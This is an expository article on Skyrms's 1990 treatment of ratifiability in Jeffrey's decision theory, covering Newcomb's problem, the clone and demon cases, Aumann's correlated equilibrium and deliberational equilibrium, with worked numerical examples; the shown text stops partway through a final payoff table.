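# Skyrms's "Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision" (1990) and deliberational equilibrium

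## The problem Jeffrey's ratifiability test was meant to solve, 1965 to 1983

An act is ratifiable if it would still look best to the agent on the supposition that she had chosen it. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) introduced ratifiability as a test for decisions in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, to repair a fault that critics had found in the first edition of 1965. Jeffrey stated the test informally. In "Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision", the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1990) defined it exactly and proved that it works in one sense but cannot do something else its supporters had hoped for. Skyrms also treated ratifiability as a kind of equilibrium, which connects it to game theory and to the study of deliberation as a process.

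Jeffrey's 1965 theory recommends acts that are signs of a good outcome but do nothing to bring it about. Its critics, and eventually Jeffrey, considered this a fault.

### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

Bayesian decision theory describes an agent by her probabilities, which measure how confident she is of various things, and her utilities, which measure how much she values them. The standard version comes from the statistician L. J. Savage's book of 1954. Savage keeps acts and states apart. States are facts the agent cannot influence, and they have probabilities. Acts have none; an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. The Savage expected utility of an act A is its average payoff, with each state K weighted by its unconditional probability:

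U(A) = Σ pr(K) · V(A & K)

Here V(A & K) is the payoff of doing A when K holds. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.3. Getting soaked has utility −10, carrying the umbrella on a dry day has utility −1, and the other two outcomes have utility 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.7 and leaving it −3, so the agent should take it. The rule also respects dominance, since an act with a higher payoff than another in every state has the higher U.

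Dominance reasoning is unreliable when the agent can influence what she has listed as states. Suppose a student lists "pass" and "fail" as her states, and that passing adds 10 to her utility while studying subtracts 1. Not studying is then better by 1 whether she passes or fails, which would be a reason not to study if studying had no effect on passing. A follower of Savage therefore has to choose states that studying cannot affect, and that requires a causal judgement before any calculation.

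Jeffrey wanted a theory that needed no such judgement. In the 1965 system acts, states and consequences are all propositions in a single algebra, and all of them have probabilities. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Since acts now have probabilities, there are also probabilities of states conditional on acts, and Jeffrey used these as the weights:

V(A) = Σ pr(K | A) · V(A & K)

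If the student's probability of passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she does not, V is 8 for studying and 3 for not studying. These values reflect the influence of the act on the result, although the formula contains no causal terms.

The single algebra has other advantages. Joyce (2000) stresses in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that V is the same however the agent divides the possibilities, whereas Savage's formula is sure to be right only when the states are fine enough to settle everything she cares about. Skyrms mentions sequential decisions, where the same proposition is first a consequence, then an act and later part of the state of the world.

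V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Jeffrey remarks in a later text, *Decision*, that one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one cannot control the weather. V ranks acts on the same scale. Evidential decision theory holds that a rational agent maximises V.

### Newcomb's problem

The problem came from a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. By the time the agent chooses, the being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

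| | Million in second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case for a predictor who is right nine times in ten, with dollars standing in for utility:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

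Under evidential decision theory, the agent should therefore take one box. Yet taking both pays $1,000 more in each column, and the agent, unlike the student, has no influence over which column she is in. If x is her unconditional probability that the million is there, U is 1,000,000x for one box and 1,000,000x + 1,000 for both, so taking both is better by Savage's rule whatever x is.

As Jeffrey notes, the conflict doesn't depend on the predictor's impressive record. V favours one box as soon as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss would be enough. The conflict can also arise in more realistic cases. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In Jeffrey's numerical version, a smoker gives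 probability 0.3 to having the bad variant. People with the bad variant continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, while for everyone else these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Continuing is then a bad sign, since the probability of cancer is 0.093 given continuing and 0.025 given quitting. On Jeffrey's payoffs, the V of continuing is 1.8 units lower than that of quitting. But a smoker who knew which variant she had would do better to continue, by 4.2 units with the bad variant and by nearly 5 with the good one, because on Fisher's hypothesis quitting gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer.

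Several philosophers responded by writing causation into the theory. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) weighted each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this act, that outcome would happen". In a 1980 book, Skyrms averaged an act's value over rival hypotheses about the causal situation, weighting each by its unconditional probability. David Lewis (1981) used "dependency hypotheses", propositions that specify how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Skyrms argued that these theories are essentially the same, and that they agree with Savage's when the states are facts the acts cannot influence. Causal decision theory in this sense tells the agent to maximise U, and so to take both boxes.

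Some evidentialists accept the conflict and defend taking one box. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, calls this stonewalling and gives its slogan as "Just one box for me, thank you." In its favor, people who take one box with Huttegger's predictor leave with $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for people who take both. The causal theorist answers that each one-boxer, given what was already in the boxes, would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. The dispute continues, and Huttegger observes that several contemporary philosophers lean towards the evidential side.

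In 1983 Jeffrey agreed that taking both boxes was the right answer in Newcomb's problem, but he still wanted to reach that answer without causal concepts.

### Deciding and performing

Jeffrey's proposal came with the maxim "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He informally defined a ratifiable decision as a decision to perform an act that has the highest estimated desirability relative to "the probability matrix an agent thinks he would have" on finally deciding to perform it. To test each act, the agent supposes that she has settled on it, adjusts her probabilities for the states accordingly, and checks whether some other act would now have a higher V. James M. Joyce, in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, describes the resulting two-stage procedure, in which the agent strikes out the acts that fail and then maximises expected utility among those that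 remain.

For this to change anything, the decision to do an act and the performance of it have to be two separate propositions. If they were one, supposing that she had decided on one box would leave the agent with no coherent way to ask how taking both would turn out. Sobel makes the point explicit. Write dA for the final decision to do A. Then, in Sobel's formal version, A is ratifiable if and only if

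V(A | dA) ≥ V(B | dA) for every alternative B,

where V(B | dA) is the average payoff of B with each state weighted by its probability given both the decision dA and the performance B. That probability exists only if the agent gives some chance, however small, to deciding on A and then doing B.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, the test works as Jeffrey hoped, provided that the being predicts the agent's final decision and that her performance tells her nothing further about the opaque box. If she decides to take one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.9, whether or not she carries out the decision. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so the decision fails the test. If she decides to take both, the probability is 0.1 and the values are $100,000 and $101,000, so the decision passes. Taking both is worth $1,000 more in each case because her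 decision already gives her all the evidence about the opaque box, and her performance determines only whether she gets the extra $1,000.

Jeffrey's example was a prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each serves 4 years, and if both stay silent, each serves 1. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. The two think alike, so each takes her own choice as strong evidence of the other's, and V is close to −4 for confessing and −1 for silence. The 1965 rule therefore recommends silence, which Jeffrey considered bad advice because confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does. Under the new test, a prisoner who supposes that she has decided on silence expects the other to be silent too, and sees that confessing would set her free, so silence is not ratifiable. If she supposes instead that she has decided to confess, she expects the other to confess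 too. Confessing is then ratifiable, because staying silent would mean serving 10 years instead of 4.

Joyce's entry singles out the assumption on which Jeffrey's test depends: knowledge of the decision must "screen off" the act from the state, so that once the agent knows what she has decided, what she does gives no further evidence about the state. The assumption was appealing because Jeffrey could state it wholly in terms of probability. Sobel considers the revision conservative for the same reason, since its only new primitive is the decision, understood as distinct from and prior to the act. But the theory does not guarantee that a given agent's probabilities will satisfy the assumption.

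### The clone

Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which they do not, and Jeffrey reported it in the same edition. The case, which Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) explains clearly, is a prisoner's dilemma with a clone. Each prisoner believes that she might fail to carry out her decision, choosing to confess and ending up silent, or the reverse. She also believes that her tendency to slip is highly correlated with her clone's, though neither causes the other. Her performance therefore gives her evidence about her clone's, even when she already knows her own decision. If she has decided to confess and then learns that she has kept silent, she has reason to think that whatever stopped her has stopped her clone as well.

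The approximate values of the two performances, in years of prison counted as negative, are these:

| Slips | Supposed decision | Confess | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the other prisoner | Confess | −4 | −10 |
| Unrelated to the other prisoner | Stay silent | 0 | −1 |
| Matched with the other prisoner | Confess | −4 | −1 |
| Matched with the other prisoner | Stay silent | −4 | −1 |

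In the matched case, confessing fails the test and silence passes, the verdict the test was supposed to overturn. Jeffrey remained sure that confessing was the right act. In the preface to the second edition, he wrote that the new rule gives the right solutions in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, an aside that Sobel suspects he added at the last moment. In *Decision*, Jeffrey wrote more bluntly that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

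The difficulty extends beyond one contrived example. The test needs some possibility of a slip between decision and act, because otherwise the rejected act has no defined value given the decision. But slips have causes, and those causes may be correlated with the state. Skyrms similarly holds that a misleading correlation can survive as long as the selected act has a probability below 1 when deliberation ends.

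Sobel found slips of this kind hard to believe in. A change of mind does not count as a slip, since the supposition is of a *final* decision, and Jeffrey's examples are death, a cerebral haemorrhage and a secret dose of sodium pentothal. It is odd to expect these to strike both prisoners or neither. Sobel still thought the case good enough, because a rule of rational choice should give the right answer in any possible problem. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, who defended evidential decision theory by appeal to the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, replied to such cases that someone facing a real decision should regard the direction of her slips as random. If she thought her act would be forced to match the outcome however she deliberated, she would have nothing to decide. Armendt grants this but replies, correctly it seems, that slips can be correlated with the state to a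 lesser degree, which leaves her a real choice and can still give the wrong act the higher V.

Sobel had a further counterexample with more natural slips. A cinema-goer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal advertisement flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the advertisement works on him. Going is therefore a sign of popcorn. If he has decided to stay in his seat, learning that he was going anyway would be evidence that the advertisement was working, so going looks better and the decision to stay is not ratifiable. Once he has decided to go, he expects popcorn, and a mishap on the way, such as being hit by a truck, would not be evidence against it, so the decision to go is ratifiable. The test therefore favors going, although he is nearly sure that there is nothing to buy and should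 stay in his seat.

By this time "ratifiable" had more than one meaning. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, kept Jeffrey's intuitive idea but compared acts by their causal utility on the assumption that one of them is chosen, and noted that Jeffrey had spelled the idea out differently. The difference matters in the case of the prisoner and her clone. On Harper's version, a prisoner who assumes that she confesses expects her clone to confess, and she holds that expectation fixed when she considers silence. She therefore compares 4 years for confessing with 10 for silence, and confessing passes the test. Harper gets this answer by using the causal independence of the two prisoners' acts, which is the kind of information Jeffrey had hoped to avoid using. Philosophers also disagreed about whether an act had to be ratifiable to be a rational choice.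 Harper held that it did, while Armendt held that an agent should maximise U even when the act that does so is not ratifiable. Skyrms wrote in 1990 that ratifiability still had no precise definition within Jeffrey's system, and that the debate over its sensitivity to causal considerations had been inconclusive.

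## Skyrms's 1990 definition and what he proved from it

Jeffrey's test relied on a gap between deciding on an act and performing it, and van Fraassen's clone case showed that this gap could cause problems. Skyrms defined ratifiability without such a gap. The agent supposes that she does A, works out the probabilities of the states given that supposition, and then uses them to calculate the expected utility of each of her acts.

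### The definition

The setting is Jeffrey's algebra of propositions, in which Skyrms picks out two finite lists. One contains the acts, exactly one of which the agent will perform. The other contains the states, exactly one of which holds. The acts have no causal influence on the states, and an act and a state together determine the payoff. For any proposition P, the Savage expected utility of an act B conditional on P is

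U(B | P) = Σ pr(K | P) · V(B & K)

This is the U that B would have if the agent learned P and revised her probabilities for the states to match. In the definition, what she learns is that she is doing the act under test:

A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

U(A | A) weights each state by its probability given A, as Jeffrey's 1965 formula does, so V(A) = U(A | A). U(B | A) also uses the probabilities given A, so it is not B's Jeffrey expected value, which uses the probabilities given B.

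The definition needs both theories. Savage's theory has no probabilities of states given acts. Jeffrey's has them, but it doesn't determine what to hold fixed when the agent imagines doing B instead of A. If the student deciding whether to study mistook passing for a state, she would hold her 0.9 probability of passing fixed while she imagined not studying. Studying would then be worth 8 and not studying 9, so studying would not be ratifiable. To avoid this mistake, she has to know that studying affects her result.

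Skyrms accepts that this is a causal judgement. He notes that Jeffrey's framework already required one to identify the acts, as propositions the agent can make true if she pleases, and he asks for another to identify the states. The theory therefore depends on causal judgements before the ratifiability test is applied, which seriously weakens the hope that ratifiability would keep causal concepts out of decision theory.

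In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the definition gives the same values as Jeffrey's own test:

| Supposition | U of one box | U of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| She takes both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both boxes is again the only act that passes the ratifiability test. Evidential decision theory compares 900,000 with 101,000, which are in different rows, while the ratifiability test compares figures within a row. An act that pays more than every other act in every state has the highest figure in every row, so it is the only ratifiable act. The test also works in the clone case, because the agent never has to consider having decided one thing and done another.

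Skyrms thought this was the only formal definition that makes sense in his framework, though he did not claim to have invented it. He considered it equivalent to Harper's, given a reasonable reading of the counterfactuals in Harper's version. Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) uses the same inequality and adds that the agent supposes her choice is irrevocable.

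A probability of a state given an act ordinarily presupposes a probability for the act. But Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues, as Wolfgang Spohn had, that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is deciding between. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, observes that the definition doesn't need these probabilities, since it uses only a probability distribution over the states for each act. The objection still applies to the results below, which concern agents whose own acts have probabilities.

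### A ratifiable act maximises U at the end

Jeffrey and other supporters of the test agreed that an act with the highest U is worth choosing. The question was whether an agent who looks for a ratifiable act will end up with one that maximises U. Skyrms measures U at the moment of truth, when deliberation ends and the chosen act gets probability 1.

For simple kinds of deliberation, the answer follows from the definition. If the agent picks a ratifiable act A, does it and conditions on having done it, her new probability for each state is her old probability given A. Her new U for any act B is therefore her old U(B | A), which is no higher than her old U(A | A) because A is ratifiable. The same is true if her confidence in A rises gradually, as long as the probabilities of the states given each act stay constant.

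Deliberation may also change those conditional probabilities, for instance if the agent comes to doubt the predictor's skill, so an act that is ratifiable at first can stop being ratifiable. Suppose Act 1 pays 1 in State 1 and nothing in State 2, while Act 2 pays nothing in State 1 and 2 in State 2. Let p be the probability of State 1 given Act 1. Then U(Act 1 | Act 1) is p and U(Act 2 | Act 1) is 2(1 − p), so Act 1 is ratifiable as long as p is at least 2/3. Suppose an agent starts with p = 0.9 and settles on Act 1, but her p falls to 0.5 while she deliberates. When she acts, U is 0.5 for Act 1 and 1 for Act 2, so she has chosen the worse act even though it was ratifiable when she began.

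The first theorem therefore requires the act to stay ratifiable. Let deliberation run from time 0 to time 1, and let the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously. If the chosen act A* is ratifiable throughout some final stretch leading up to time 1, however short, then A* maximises U at time 1. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at time 1 some other act B has a higher U than A*.
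2. At time 1 A* has probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing. Hence U(B | A*) is greater than U(A* | A*) at time 1.
3. Both quantities are averages of fixed payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states given A*. Those probabilities change continuously, so the difference between the two quantities does too.
4. If a continuous difference is positive at time 1, it is already positive for some interval just before. During that interval B beats A* on the supposition of A*, so A* is not ratifiable, which contradicts the assumption.

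The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it relies on the agent's final probabilities, which her choice has helped to shape. Suppose in the two-act example that she is certain Act 1 goes with State 1 and Act 2 with State 2, and starts out 90 per cent confident of doing Act 1. U is then 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2. If she does Act 2 anyway, she becomes certain of State 2, and U becomes 2 for Act 2 and 0 for Act 1. Both acts are ratifiable throughout, so the theorem applies to whichever one she picks and doesn't help her choose between them.

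### The Nice Demon

Some evidentialists had hoped that V and U would always agree by the moment of truth, so that an evidentialist who deliberated to the end would get the causal theorist's answers without the causal theory. Skyrms first explains why this hope needs restating. At the moment of truth the chosen act has probability 1, so its V and U are trivially equal. Every other act has probability 0, which leaves the probabilities of the states given that act undefined, so it has no V to compare with its U. The best available substitute is the limit of its V as deliberation nears its end.

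He then sets three conditions on deliberation. Every act has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 until time 1, when one of them gets probability 1. The probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, since a sudden jump could produce agreement by "a kind of deliberational miracle". Deliberation is also coherent, so nobody can exploit the changes in the agent's beliefs to sell her a set of bets that loses whatever happens. According to the second theorem, no model of deliberation that meets these conditions makes V and U agree in the limit from every coherent starting point.

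To prove this, he needs only one starting point from which they cannot agree. A nice demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will do and arranged the state so that she gets a reward if the prediction is correct. The payoffs are the same as in the example above, and each probability in the table is the joint probability of an act and a state.

| | Payoff in State 1 | Payoff in State 2 | Probability with State 1 | Probability with State 2 |
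|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly, and coherent deliberation cannot weaken that certainty. At the start, her fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong is zero, so she would give a bettor one for free. If her probability of an error later rose to 0.05, the bettor could sell the bet back to her for 5 cents, and she would lose 5 cents whatever the demon had predicted.

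Until time 1, then, the probability of State 1 given Act 1 is 1, and so is the probability of State 2 given Act 2. V stays at 1 for Act 1 and at 2 for Act 2, so these are also its limits as time approaches 1. At time 1 the agent does one of the acts and becomes certain of the matching state. If she does Act 1, U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. If she does Act 2, U is 0 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. In both cases the rejected act has a U of 0, but its V has not moved towards 0.

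This matters more if she ends up doing Act 1, because V and U then rank the two acts in opposite orders. If she does Act 2, both rank it first and differ only over how bad Act 1 was. An agent who follows U has some reason to end up doing Act 1, since U starts at 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2. An evidentialist may reply that V is the better guide, because Act 2 yields 2 if the demon is as reliable as she believes. But that reply still requires choosing between V and U, and the hope was to avoid that choice.

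The proof relies on the two zeros in the table, because coherence keeps a probability of 0 at 0, whereas a small positive probability can grow. In a note, Skyrms concedes that his argument may not be decisive against people who want to show agreement only for special kinds of rational agent. They could argue that such an agent should not have the initial probabilities in his example.

Jeffrey imposes a restriction of this sort in his treatment of Fisher's smoker. The probabilities of smoking and of cancer given each gene variant cannot be 0 or 1, and they stay fixed while the smoker's probability of having the bad variant moves to 1 or to 0. The probabilities of cancer given continuing and given quitting start at 0.093 and 0.025. They converge to 0.2 if she becomes certain of the bad variant and to 0.01 if she becomes certain of the good one, and V comes to favour continuing, as U does. This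 is not quite the agreement in the theorem, because her opinion about her genes changes and her probability of continuing ends at 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 1. Jeffrey himself calls it a "quasi-decision problem".

Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalised ratifiability differently and also found that the two theories coincide under certain restrictions on beliefs. Such results are compatible with the theorem, which shows only that the theories disagree from at least one coherent starting point. Huttegger later partly reconciled the theories by changing the assumptions about how deliberation works.

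### The ratifiability lemma

Skyrms also asked when an agent can be sure in advance that she will choose a ratifiable act. Suppose she is about to receive one of finitely many pieces of information, will condition on it, and will then choose an act that maximises U. She knows all this, as well as which act she would choose after each piece of information and how she would break ties. By the ratifiability lemma, she is then already certain that she will choose an act that is ratifiable by her present probabilities.

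For example, with the payoffs in Titelbaum's umbrella case, taking the umbrella has the higher U whenever the probability of rain is above 1/11. Suppose the agent will hear one of three forecasts, which would put her probability of rain at 0.6, 0.2 or 0.05. She will take the umbrella after either of the first two and leave it at home after the third. If she learns only that she will take it, she can infer that the forecast will be one of the first two. Her probability of rain is then between 0.2 and 0.6, so taking the umbrella is still best.

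The general proof has the same structure. Learning that she will do A is equivalent to learning that she will get one of the results that lead her to A, and A maximises U given each of those results. The U of any act given that one of these results occurs is a weighted average of its U given each, with the same weights for every act. So an act that is best given each result is also best given that one of them occurs, which means A is best given that she will do A. An act that is not ratifiable therefore cannot be her choice after any result, and has probability 0. She might get the information by watching or thinking rather than from an ordinary experiment.

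In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so an agent who meets the conditions of the lemma gives one-boxing probability 0 from the start. The probability of the million given one-boxing is then undefined, as is the V of one-boxing, so one cannot even say that V favours one box. The conditions do not rule out the Nice Demon case, however. If the agent will learn the state, then with full self-knowledge she will do Act 1 in State 1 and Act 2 in State 2, and she can consistently start with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

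The disappearance of Newcomb's problem gives evidentialists little support, because it depends on the agent knowing that she will maximise U. An agent who expected to maximise V would not have this reason to rule out one-boxing. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that valid ratificationist arguments implicitly presuppose causal decision theory, and the lemma fits that claim well. The lemma also requires self-knowledge that is sometimes impossible, as in Skyrms's Mean Demon problem, where no act is ratifiable.

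### Aumann's correlated equilibrium

A well-known result in game theory relies on the same lemma. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann found it unclear why players should expect one another to play their parts in such an equilibrium. On the Bayesian view, each player should form probabilities for what the others will do and maximise expected utility. Aumann showed that players who do so arrive at a more general kind of equilibrium.

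To define it, imagine a chance device that selects a combination of acts, one for each player, with probabilities that everyone knows. The device tells each player her own part and nothing else. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from her instruction while the others follow theirs. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column yields | Column dares |
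|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the device selects each combination except mutual daring with probability 1/3, neither player has a reason to disobey. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so she expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 from daring and 6 from yielding. Each player gets 5 on average, more than the 4⅔ each would get in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently.

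A player who obeys in this game performs a ratifiable act. Her states are the other players' acts, and her own act is best by the probabilities of those states conditional on that act. Aumann's theorem does not need the device. If it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected utility given her private information, and all started from the same probabilities, then their acts form a correlated equilibrium. As Skyrms reconstructs the argument, the lemma makes each player certain of choosing a ratifiable act, which the equilibrium requires. If the players also already know what everyone will do, they are at a Nash equilibrium. Aumann arrived at ratifiability without contact with the philosophers, though he did not isolate the concept.

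He did address how a player's own choice could help her guess what the others will do, a puzzle they would have recognised. His answer was that she is conditioning on the information that leads her to make the choice, not on the choice itself. Likewise, in the lemma, an act is informative only because it reveals which result the agent received.

The assumption of shared starting probabilities is essential, and Aumann acknowledged that the Bayesian approach does not entail it. Without it, the players are only at a "subjective" correlated equilibrium, which rules out very little. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which each player expects to gain 3. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, goes further and argues that correlated equilibrium is not an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality.

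### Skyrms's verdict

Skyrms did not recommend ratifiability as a repair for *The Logic of Decision*. An agent can apply the test only after identifying states that her acts do not influence, and at that point it is simpler to choose the act with the highest U. He thought the concept mattered mainly because it raised questions about whether rational choice requires equilibrium, how deliberation proceeds, how individual decisions are related to games, and what follows from an agent's knowledge of herself.

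Skyrms called the existence of ratifiable acts a delicate matter and proved no general theorem about it. Halpern later proved that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent can randomise among her acts without losing utility by doing so and if the decision to randomise is not itself evidence about the state. The proof closely follows the standard one for the existence of a Nash equilibrium. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms applied ratifiability to evolutionary game theory, where an evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare mutants cannot displace once it is common. He argued that a variant of ratifiability is the right generalisation of that concept when individuals tend to meet others of their own type, as relatives do.

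## Deliberational equilibrium and decisions with no ratifiable act

Halpern's existence proof applies to agents who can randomise without penalty. Other agents may have no ratifiable act. In the 1990 paper, Skyrms gave the example of the Mean Demon, who has predicted which of two acts the agent will do and punishes her if the prediction is right.

| | State 1 (demon predicted Act 1) | State 2 (demon predicted Act 2) |
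|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly. If she supposes that she does Act 1, she expects to lose 50 and sees that she would lose nothing by doing Act 2 instead. If she supposes that she does Act 2, she expects to lose 100 and sees that she would lose nothing by doing Act 1 instead. Neither act is ratifiable, so she cannot have the self-knowledge that the ratifiability lemma requires. Suppose she still knows that she will maximise U, but not how she would break a tie. Skyrms points out that the only consistent probabilities are then 2/3 for Act 1 and 1/3 for Act 2. With these probabilities, both acts have a U of −33⅓, so either act maximises U.

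Randomising would give her a ratifiable act under Halpern's conditions, but Skyrms doubted that one could rely on such conditions. Randomising might lose her more than it gains, and the demon might predict that she will randomise, or even predict the result.

Skyrms advises an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable to "forget about ratifiability" and do whatever has the highest U at present, although she will regret it. He credits this view to Wlodek Rabinowicz. If she thinks the two acts equally likely, U is −25 for Act 1 and −50 for Act 2, so she should do Act 1. But if she is already 90 per cent confident of doing Act 1, U is −45 for Act 1 and −10 for Act 2, so she should do Act 2. Which act she should do therefore depends on when she stops deliberating, and the paper has no theory of how her probabilities should change before then. Skyrms developed that theory in a 1986 article, "Deliberational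 Equilibria", and in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

### Rules that seek the good

In an ordinary decision, the agent calculates U once and does the best act. Against the Mean Demon, the calculation gives her new evidence. If Act 1 looks better, she becomes more confident that she will do it, and so more confident that the demon has predicted it. That lowers the U of Act 1, which gives her a reason to revise her confidence again.

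Skyrms represents the agent at each stage by her state of indecision, meaning her current probabilities for her own acts. Its value, which he calls the status quo, is the average U of the acts weighted by those probabilities. She then shifts probability towards acts that look better than the status quo, but she doesn't jump straight to the one that looks best, because further feedback might change her mind. Pacuit (2012), summarising Skyrms's book in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, says that an agent who recognises this possibility must keep deliberating or be incoherent, provided that deliberating doesn't itself make her worse off.

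The theory allows many rules for shifting probability. As Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, explains, a rule seeks the good if it meets two conditions. It raises the probability of an act only if that act has a higher U than the status quo, and it raises the total probability of all such acts. One example is the Darwin rule, which Skyrms adapted from evolutionary game theory, where strategies that do better than average become more common:

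new p(A) = p(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

The rule needs positive utilities, so add 100 to every payoff in the Mean Demon problem. This changes nothing about which act is better. If p is the probability of Act 1, then U is 100 − 50p for Act 1 and 100p for Act 2. Starting from p = 0.5, the first step gives 0.5 × 75 / 62.5 = 0.6, and deliberation continues as follows:

| Step | p(Act 1) | U(Act 1) | U(Act 2) | Status quo |
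|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 66.5 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

The probability of Act 1 approaches 2/3, where the two acts are equally good and the rule leaves the probability unchanged. This point is a deliberational equilibrium. It is also stable, since an agent who starts above 2/3 moves down to it. Adding 1,000 instead of 100 would slow her down, so that her first step from 0.5 would take her only to about 0.506, but the equilibrium would be the same.

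The acts also balance at 2/3 with the Nice Demon's original payoffs, but the balance is unstable. Under the Darwin rule, an agent who starts with a probability of 0.7 for Act 1 moves to 0.73 and on towards certainty, while one who starts at 0.6 drops to 0.53 and ends up doing Act 2.

Skyrms's other main rule comes from John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let c(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds the status quo, or zero if it does not. Then

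new p(A) = (k · p(A) + c(A)) / (k + the sum of c over all acts)

The constant k measures the agent's caution. With k = 100 and the original payoffs, an agent facing the Mean Demon moves from 0.5 to 0.556, then to 0.586, and on towards 2/3. With k = 1 she jumps from 0.5 to 0.96, falls to 0.02, and then keeps swinging between about 0.99 and 0.02. An equilibrium can therefore exist even if a given agent never reaches it.

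### Existence, and the link to Nash equilibrium

Pacuit states that if there are finitely many acts and states, and the agent's probabilities for the states respond continuously to her deliberation, then a deliberational equilibrium exists for any rule that seeks the good, and all such rules have the same equilibria.

The proof can use Nash's rule, which is continuous. Together with the feedback, the rule maps each combination of act and state probabilities to a combination of the same kind, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination is mapped to itself. No act is better than the status quo at that point, since Nash's rule would otherwise shift probability towards it. Any other rule that seeks the good also leaves this combination unchanged, because it may raise the probability only of acts that are better than the status quo.

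In a game, the other players' acts take the place of the states. If the players' initial probabilities and rules are common knowledge, each player can work through the others' calculations and adopt the results as her beliefs about what they will do. All the players are then at a deliberational equilibrium if and only if their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's state of indecision is also what the others believe about her, and at equilibrium no act improves on it given her beliefs about the others. A mixed strategy can therefore be a player's state of indecision, without a coin toss. In the Mean Demon problem, treated as a game in which the demon gains what the agent loses, the Nash equilibrium also gives Act 1 a probability of 2/3.

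Deliberation can also select among Nash equilibria. In one of Harper's games, Column threatens to be aggressive unless Row complies, but carrying out the threat would hurt Column too. In one Nash equilibrium, Row complies because of the threat. In another, Row defies it and Column backs down. If both players start undecided, the Darwin rule raises the probability that Column backs down from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69 and 0.78, and Row comes to defy the threat. Harper considers this the right answer but finds the learning behind it hard to interpret. If Row held fixed her probabilities for Column's acts given her own, the numbers would require a probability of 1.2 that Column backs down given that Row defies. Skyrms's defence relies on general coherence results that don't require this kind of updating.

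Harper's main objection is that the process can lead to an equilibrium that rational players would avoid. Player 1 can end the game with A, or choose L or R. If she doesn't choose A, Player 2 replies with l or r without seeing which of the other two she chose. Player 2 does best by answering L with l and R with r. Player 1's payoffs are these:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L | 1 | 0 |
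| R | 0.8 | 0.2 |

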